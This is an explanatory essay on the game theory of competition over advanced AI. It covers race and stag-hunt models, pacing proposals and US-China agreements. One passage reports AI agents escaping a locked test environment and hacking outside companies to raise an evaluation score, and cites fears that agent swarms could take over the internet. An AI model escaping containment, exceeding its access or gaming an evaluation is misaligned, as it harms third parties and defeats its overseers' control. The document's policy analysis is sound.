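# Racing, restraint and concealment in the competition for advanced AI: the game theory and what it means for international agreements

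## The contest over advanced AI and the terms used to analyse it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Each has to decide how fast to develop, how much to spend on safety and how much to reveal, and the right decision depends partly on what its rivals do. Governments face much the same problem, because they can fund, restrict or shield the companies on their territory. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with situations in which the result for each party depends on everybody's choices. Economists and political scientists use it to work out when competitors in AI will race, when they could slow down together, and what would make an agreement between them hold.

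A *race* is a contest in which each actor gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. *Pacing* means continuing to develop, but no faster than safety work can keep up. A *disaster* is an accident or loss of control that harms every competitor, whoever caused it. The possibility of disaster distinguishes this contest from an ordinary race for a patent. In *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical study of two competing firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat disaster as an event that permanently cuts both firms' profits to zero. In their model, the likelihood of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced the technology, so being behind does not protect the other firm.

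### The players and their stakes

Three American laboratories lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind can draw on the rest of Google for funding. OpenAI and Anthropic must raise or earn what they spend, so a year of slower progress would presumably hurt them more. In a January 2026 panel transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the company's revenue at about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and speaks of a $30 trillion market. A laboratory that slowed alone would put some of that at risk.

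Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are some months behind their American rivals and may have a somewhat different goal. The Associated Press reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) that American companies are pursuing the most advanced models with the best chips and ever larger data centres, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper, open-source models. Washington bars China from buying the most advanced chips, and Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation in the lead "wins".

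The people best placed to know disagree about the size of the American lead. In a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent places China second and "trailing substantially". Amodei told the January panel that America's adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace". JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced computing, and credits China with deep engineering talent and low-cost models. In its account of where the contest may stand in 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and urges them not to squander it. Anthropic's estimates call for some caution because the company is itself a competitor and Amodei argues for keeping chips from China.

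It is also unclear what a country would gain by leading. Amodei has written that China-linked projects could dominate democracies militarily if they got ahead, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* finds Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as a good model. A country can lead in cyberattack and trail in robotics, and a lead on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. The objection matters as much for the theory as for the politics, because the value of coming first is an input to every model of a race, and if that value is modest, much of the case for hurrying no longer holds.

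### Games, best replies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes from a player's point of view, and they can combine money, security and the risk of disaster. In the example below, a leading laboratory and a follower can each develop AI slowly or fast. The numbers are invented, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

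| | Follower goes slowly | Follower goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes slowly** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Leader goes fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. Going fast is the follower's best reply whatever the leader does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the leader goes slowly, and 1 rather than 0 if the leader goes fast. The leader can slow down alone and still stay ahead, and it prefers the lower risk, so its best reply to a fast follower is to go slowly, which gives it 3 rather than 2. The top right cell is therefore an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

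Now suppose the lead is thin. A fast follower would overtake a slow leader, so the leader's payoff in the top right cell drops from 3 to 1. The leader's best reply to a fast follower is now to go fast too, which moves the equilibrium to the bottom right, where the payoffs are 2 and 1. Both players would prefer the top left, with 4 and 2, but neither can get there by moving alone. An equilibrium is a prediction of where play settles, and it can be an outcome that every player dislikes. Amodei's view of China has this structure. In Bauschard's summary of it, the democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead.

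The example assumes that both players know the numbers. In practice, each has *private information*, meaning knowledge about its own capability, progress or intentions that its rivals lack. A follower that cannot tell whether the leader is far ahead or only slightly ahead does not know which of the two games it is playing.

A *signal* is an action from which others infer private information. It is more persuasive the more an actor with something to hide would lose by copying it. Any chief executive can praise safety without losing anything. Giving outside inspectors full access would hurt any company somewhat, and one with bad practices to conceal the most. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the New York Assembly member Alex Bores, who observed that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was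 OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

### Speed, care and openness

People who ask AI companies to "slow down" often have more than one thing in mind. Speed is how quickly a developer raises the capability of its models. Care is how much testing, safeguarding and monitoring it does at a given speed. Openness is how much it lets rivals, governments and the public see. A developer can change any of these without changing the others. Chinese laboratories are hurrying to catch up, but they let anyone download many of their models. Most American laboratories keep their designs secret. A developer that does not release its strongest model may look slower than it is.

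Theorists tend to model only one or two of the choices developers face. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, both firms advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop. The model leaves out how careful the firms are, and they add openness later, as the delay before one firm learns that the other has stopped. They describe a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which developers instead choose how much safety to give up for speed, and choose only once, without observing or responding to each other. A result about one of these choices may not apply to another. For example, openness that helps two firms stop together does not necessarily make either of them more careful.

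Practical proposals mix all three. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for outside evaluators inside every leading company (openness), common safety standards (care) and limits on the rate of unchecked progress (speed). Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the contrary advice to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities", so that the two countries could cooperate on risks while still competing on capabilities. That works as long as taking care slows development only a little. Where proper testing takes months, an agreement on care also limits speed.

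### Fear of the technology and fear of the rival

On a Tuesday in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Bessent gave the opposite warning the same day: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. Axios reported both statements.

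Coxon fears the technology, as does his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Anyone who believes this has a reason to slow down and to want everyone else to do the same.

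In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry, and the reason gets stronger as the rival gets closer. Some kinds of cooperation are still possible, however. By October, Bessent was proposing a warning system with China for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*), which would not require either country to slow down.

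Many people hold both fears, and the combination can lead them to favour either racing or restraint. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, partly because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". On that view, fear of the technology is a reason to stay ahead, because the careful party should get there first. This argument holds only if the leader is careful enough to avoid disaster itself. Hubinger, who works for Amodei and believes the company is trying its best, says that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Bauschard, from outside the company, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength.

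### The calls for pacing in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange. The two men were milder on the panel they shared. Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would take coordination, and Amodei wished for Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years instead of his own one or two. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries made this impossible, because a deal for both sides to slow down would be hard to enforce. He said that without chip sales to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it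 out.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

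A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list saved by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Gottheimer (2026) reported more than 1,300 within a week in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Amodei signed. The signatories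 wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, and they disagree among themselves about much else, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows.

On 3 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws also supported coordinated pacing and called the recent incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

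Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He argued for slowing now because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents will do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two spent studying them would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. Limits on speed would have to wait for other companies and governments, and Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination between American companies are "legally challenging"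 and need government support. He had sounded much more optimistic in January, when he spoke of settling matters with Hassabis.

Trent (2026) noted in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours. Their endorsements are weak signals because agreeing required no sacrifice. The evaluators are a stronger signal because people with employee-like access can report a broken promise, though their presence doesn't slow development by itself. Beijing responded critically to Amodei's essay, which asked for both cooperation with China and continued limits on its chips. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* of a "Cold War playbook".

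Some opponents reject pacing outright. They argue that defences against misuse come from hands-on experience and that a pause would make the world less safe (Improve the News, *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*). Trent regards pacing as a "moat" around the leading companies. Karpf would welcome a slower race but does not want the industry, least of all the company now winning, to set the pace.

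By November Amodei was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with his answer at Davos in January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. One of his reasons for opposing a stop, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, no longer applies if everybody stops, as the question at Davos supposed, but the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely still do. Someone with those reasons may well prefer that all sides slow down rather than race or halt, an outcome that a game with only "race" and "stop" as options leaves out.

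## When racing is the best choice and when stopping is

A game with only two options, racing and stopping, is still the place to begin, because most of the public argument is about whether a country that takes the danger seriously should stop when its rival might not. People who say it shouldn't usually call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Others call it a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. (Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.) Which game fits depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be compared with the prize.

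### Two sides, two choices

The version here follows *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher. Each side either builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, or stops. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If the first side to build can control its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. With probability q, the first builder loses control, and both sides lose D in the resulting disaster. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first.

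If the rival stops, a side that builds gains W with probability 1 − q and suffers D with probability q, so building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and stopping is worth 0. If the rival builds, a side that stops loses W if the rival keeps control and D if the rival loses control. A side that also builds is as likely to win W as to lose it, so the gain and loss cancel on average and only the risk of disaster remains.

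| A side's payoff | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It stops** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **It builds** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

In the right-hand column building is always better, by (1 − q)W, unless disaster is certain. In the left-hand column it depends. Building alone beats stopping only if (1 − q)W is larger than qD, which means that q must be below

q∗ = W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q∗ and a stag hunt above it. In both cases, each side prefers a joint stop, which gives it 0, to a joint race, which gives it −qD. But the joint stop is an equilibrium only above q∗.

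Take W = 1 and D = 9, so that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Then q∗ is 10%. These are the payoffs on either side of it:

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Build alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Stop alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, a side gains by breaking an agreement to stop, but at 20% it ends up worse off than if it had kept its word, even if it gets away with the breach. An agreement at 20% therefore doesn't strictly need punishments. Each side needs only to be sure that the other has stopped, which the essay calls the hard part.

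The threshold falls as D rises. It is 50% if D is 1, 20% if D is 4, and 1% if D is 99. The essay cites what several heads of AI companies have said about the chance of an AI takeover. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10% or more, and Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". A 10% chance is right at the threshold if D is 9 and far above it if D is 99. One reader of the essay objected that W could be as large as D, since the winner might get to shape the whole future, and an ageing leader might hope that superintelligence would arrive in time to save his own life. For anyone who thinks so, a joint stop is stable only if q is above 50%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether a joint stop is stable.

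### Losing badly, deadlock and harmony

The threshold q∗ does not depend on how bad defeat would be, although the usual reason for racing is that defeat would be terrible. Let L be the loss from defeat, which may be much larger than W. L affects only the outcomes in which the rival builds, and q∗ comes from comparing the options when the rival does not build. Raising L from 1 to 100 therefore leaves the threshold at 10%.

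The essay is right about that, but L still affects how much a side must trust its rival before stopping is the better choice. Suppose q = 20%, with W = 1 and D = 9 as before. If L is also 1, a side does better by stopping if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop. If L is 5, that threshold rises to 71%. Fear of a ruinous defeat therefore makes two suspicious governments less likely to both stop, even though the game remains a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

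A different game can arise when losing is less bad than winning is good, as it might be if the losing country shared in the new medicines and economic growth. With W = 1 and L = 0.5, each side expects to gain from a joint race as long as q is below about 2.7%. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. Both sides prefer racing together to stopping together, so neither would gain from an agreement to stop. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe, and good for nearly everyone whoever builds it, can want to race without misunderstanding the game. People who disagree with them are disagreeing about the values of q and L.

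In *harmony*, each side prefers to stop whatever the other does. The basic game is harmony only if disaster is certain, because it makes the strong assumption that the first AI settles everything and a second builder adds no danger. Suppose the losing side may finish its own AI, and that with probability k this AI would be capable of causing the same disaster if it escaped control. Joining the race then adds to the risk, and once q is above W/(kD), stopping is the best reply even if the other side builds. With W = 1, D = 9 and k = 1, this threshold is 11%, and the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%. With k = 0.5, the threshold is 22%.

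### The argument that breakout is too easy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 passage that the essay quotes. By the time Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to worry about its safety, he wrote, both will also have realised that economic and military predominance is at stake and that a few months' delay could leave a country behind for good. He argued that any arms-control deal would be unstable in a tight race, because either side could break out of it, reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage. He added that climate treaties have not gone well, even though they address a much easier problem.

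The first part of this deserves more attention than it usually gets. News that raises a government's estimate of q, such as a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, may also raise its estimate of W, and q∗ rises with W. The point about breakout is weaker, because a lone builder already wins for certain in the basic game. Above q∗, even a sure victory is not worth the risk of disaster. Easy breakout is fatal to an agreement if q is below q∗, or if one side suspects that the other believes it is. Aschenbrenner does mention that suspicion, as the fear that others will act on the incentive.

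Hunter Ash, another opponent quoted in the essay, argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so nobody can retaliate afterwards. Ash writes that the logic of deterrence therefore fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the game above, 50% is the threshold only when D equals W. Defeat by a rival also means a loss of W, so Ash's figure amounts to treating the end of humanity as no worse than that defeat.

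The mathematical paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by a different argument. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize has to be before a first strike makes sense. In the paper's AI race, waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the harm from a disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. The same is true in the right-hand column of the first table, where −qD appears in both rows and cancels. The mathematics is correct, but it applies to a country whose rival is going to build anyway. If the rival would stop when the country did, D would affect the decision again.

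### RAND's two models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, finds, despite its title, that the race can be either game. In its model, two countries are racing and neither can stop. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of being the one to develop AGI.

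Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. If the rival has already accelerated, both countries will pay c anyway, so accelerating as well brings the same gain for nothing. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 2, so a cost of 1 makes a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 a stag hunt. The gain can never exceed half the difference between A and B, here 4, because acceleration cannot do more than turn an even chance into a certainty. A pair of governments that both put c above that figure could hold to the baseline pace however much speed helped.

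Real countries choose repeatedly. In the repeated version of the game, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, both countries earn a return on ordinary AI progress. Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country picks a pace and sticks to it. With the numbers above and c = 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will still keep to the baseline as long as each earns at least 0.11 more per round when both do so than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1.

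Patience probably isn't rewarded in this way. Developers with newer models tend to attract more customers and investors, so a developer that accelerates alone probably earns more before AGI arrives, not less. If it earns just 0.2 more per round, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the baseline pace is stable only if c is above 3.8. In that case, a distant AGI makes restraint harder.

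A threat can fix this. Both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Suppose each country gets 1 per round when both keep to the baseline, 0.9 when both accelerate, and 1.2 when it accelerates alone. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the threat is easily strong enough to keep both at the baseline. With a 50% chance it narrowly fails, because the game may well end before the punishment outweighs the gain from accelerating alone. Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of AGI fixed, but they note that it could grow as knowledge accumulates. If so, an agreement that was stable for years could break down as AGI gets close, which is when Aschenbrenner expects it to. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

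A later RAND paper reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but in the one-shot game both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each strengthens the incentive to compete. The result probably differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because a grim trigger deters only if the betrayed country can still retaliate in the next round, and a wonder weapon or a successful first strike might prevent that. Root finds an opening for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.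 Both papers find that shared danger creates room for a deal.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that a moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage", and pointed to a $53 billion plan for superintelligence that Alibaba had just announced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) addresses that objection on its own terms by examining when a purely selfish state would pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral, but anyone can check the mathematics.

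Four quantities determine whether a state does better by racing or pausing. The *capability gap* sets the leader's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. The *size of the prize* is the difference between winning safely and losing safely, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *cost of uncontrolled AI*, C, is measured in units of the value of a safe win. *Technical uncertainty* determines how reliably a speed advantage leads to victory. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. But pausing slows a state down, so between equal rivals with low uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time.

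The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following thresholds for C. The first row has equal rivals, a prize of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, and each later row changes one thing.

| | Both pausing is an equilibrium if C is above | Both racing is an equilibrium if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Prize of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
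| Leader has a 90% chance of winning | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Equal rivals always race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times is Trust, a stag hunt in which either a joint pause or a joint race can last. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where each rival pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize and more uncertainty both make pausing more attractive, because they reduce what a state can gain by racing.

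In the last row, when C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, and the laggard races anyway because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. This world, Subversion, has no counterpart in the basic game. It ought to worry anyone who expects American restraint to bring Chinese restraint, because a leader's willingness to pause may be what gives the laggard its chance.

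Two features of the model make it less favourable to a moratorium than the paper's title suggests. First, the states never really stop. If both "pause", one of them still wins, but safely, so the model describes a perfectly careful race more than a ban. A permanent ban would deny both states the prize, and a state that expected to win might like that much less. Second, the uncertainty in the model is only about who wins. Someone always does in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

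*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the paper, says that current investment and rhetoric suggest governments still see more to gain from racing than to lose, and it does not claim that the great powers have reached the threshold. It takes the view that the perceived cost is rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the international safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The order is poor evidence of a lasting trend, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Public worry has been steadier than government policy, but only governments' beliefs matter in this model.

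Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, written in November for Just Security, an online forum on law and security. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, this is true only if each state can count on the other to show restraint too. Restraint by one side alone is rational only in the game called harmony.

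Babic and Wong (2026) also see a stag hunt between the United States and China, but with a different prize for cooperating. That prize is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other, or a reckless use of AI in a conflict. Cooperation of this kind would be much easier because neither country would have to stop building anything, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

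### Equal odds, a single winner and an agreed risk

In the basic game, each side is equally likely to win a joint race. Suppose instead that one side would win it 80% of the time, with W = 1 and D = 9 as before. The threshold q∗ stays at 10%, because either side wins if it builds alone. But when q is below about 6%, the favourite prefers a joint race to a joint stop. It is then in deadlock and has no reason to sign an agreement, while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma.

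An article in Lawfare concludes that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. Cooperation could help both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. But Roussel and colleagues share the common intuition that rivals are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched. Both views can be right, because evenly matched rivals gain the least from a joint race, but each also has the best chance of winning if it cheats.

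The first cheat's chance of winning depends on how soon the other side notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in controls, treats this chance as a separate variable. It might be close to 50% if the victim finds out quickly and starts building too, and could be much higher if the cheat builds up a large lead first. In the basic game, a cheat with a 70% chance of winning gains by cheating only if q is below about 4%, compared with 10% for a cheat who is certain to win. A cheat with a 50% chance never gains. How easy it is to break out therefore depends partly on monitoring, which governments can improve.

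The assumption of a single winner is harder to defend. In the game, whoever comes first gets W, as if the first superintelligence could disarm every rival or prevent it from catching up. A country that loses the race might still have nuclear missiles on submarines, and it might have a comparable AI a few months later. Bauschard's doubts about what a lead in AI is worth apply here too. If coming first brings only a quarter of the advantage that racers imagine, W falls from 1 to 0.25 and q∗ from 10% to 2.7%. A smaller advantage from winning therefore strengthens the case for stopping, and so does the risk that the losers' unfinished systems could still cause a disaster after the race is over.

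Finally, the game gives both sides the same q, and Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that the two sides disagree about q, with W = 1 and D = 9. A government that puts q at 5% will build whatever its rival does. A rival that puts q at 20% would stop if the other side did, but it knows the other side won't, so it builds too.

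## One side fears the technology and the other does not

People who work on AI disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) collects several estimates, though they define disaster slightly differently. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. One forecasting group gave 25%, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, gives 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. In survey data that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is the threshold q∗ between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Two researchers, or two competitors, could therefore agree on everything else and still disagree about which game the competitors are playing.

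### The game with unequal beliefs

This invented example keeps W = 1 and D = 9 but gives the two sides different values of q. A *confident actor* thinks disaster unlikely enough that it would build even if its rival stopped. A *frightened actor* thinks disaster likely enough that it would rather nobody built the technology yet. Here the confident actor puts q at 5% and the frightened actor puts it at 30%. Each column gives the payoffs as one actor sees them.

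| | Confident actor (q = 5%) | Frightened actor (q = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +0.50 | −2.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −2.7 |
| It stops alone | −1.40 | −3.4 |

The confident actor builds regardless of what its rival does. The frightened actor dislikes every outcome in which anybody builds, but if its rival builds, it does better by building too (−2.7) than by holding back (−3.4). The only equilibrium is therefore a race, and an outsider could not tell the two actors apart by their behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that governments will reason like the frightened actor, and that officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

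The frightened actor would stop if it trusted its rival to stop. If it doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, and thinks the rival will stop with probability p, its expected loss is 3.4(1 − p) from stopping and 2.0p + 2.7(1 − p) from building. Stopping is better when p is above about 26%. That threshold is fairly low, but two frightened actors who both trust each other less than that will race, and each will end up with −2.7 when it could have had 0.

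Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) credits him with setting off the British bomb project in this way. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

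### When fear is enough to stop alone

In the table, joining the race does not make disaster more likely, so an actor that stops alone gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on the same reasoning, since it gives the second mover no chance of control, and even a poor chance of controlling a hastily deployed AI is better than none.

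The answer changes if a second racer adds to the danger, for example by making both sides hurry. Let the risk of disaster be q₁ with one racer and q₂ with two. Stopping alone is worth −(1 − q₁)W − q₁D, and joining is worth −q₂D. Stopping is therefore better if

q₂ − q₁ > (1 − q₁)W / D.

For the frightened actor, with q₁ = 30%, the right-hand side is about 8 percentage points, so that actor should stop alone if a second racer would raise the risk above about 38%. If each side's AI had an independent 30% chance of causing the disaster, two of them would bring the risk to 51%, well above that threshold. A second racer that merely repeated the leader's work a few months later might add almost no risk. To justify stopping alone, the confident actor would need to believe that its own entry would raise the risk from 5% to nearly 16%.

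The loss from defeat, L, matters here, although it had no effect on q∗. If the frightened actor thinks defeat would be five times as bad as winning would be good, stopping alone is its best choice only if a second racer would raise the risk from 30% to at least 60%.

An actor that drops out can also spend its effort on safety. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives an example in which unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. The actor's best policy is then to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning. In the game above, the frightened actor does better by dropping out if its safety work would cut the lone racer's risk from 30% to below about 21%. This requires the rival to use the research, and Grace grants that it might not. She also warns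 that the answer is sensitive to the numbers.

Gan estimates how much one laboratory's restraint would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his illustrative model, three equal laboratories race through the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If one laboratory cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same low level would lower the risk to 6%, so the laboratory acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction the rule would. Most of that 27% comes from the laboratory's own cut. Each laboratory contributes a third of the hazard in the model, so the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not slowed at all.

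*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company pausing alone might sacrifice its lead and years of effort without reducing the danger to anyone. Gan's figures suggest instead that the world would be somewhat safer. With W = 1 and D = 9, an actor that believed those figures would stop alone, because stopping is worth about −5.6 and racing about −6.8. The laboratories in Gan's model keep racing because they count only their own lost future value in a catastrophe, and not everybody else's losses. Real companies also have financial commitments that discourage stopping. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. Such commitments may make it hard for a company to stop even if its chief executive fears the technology.

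### Stopping from behind

The 38% figure assumes that the frightened actor has an even chance of winning. If its chance is only 10%, it should stop alone if a second racer would raise the risk above about 32%. If it has no chance, it should stop if a second racer would raise the risk at all, because by competing it would add danger to a race it is bound to lose.

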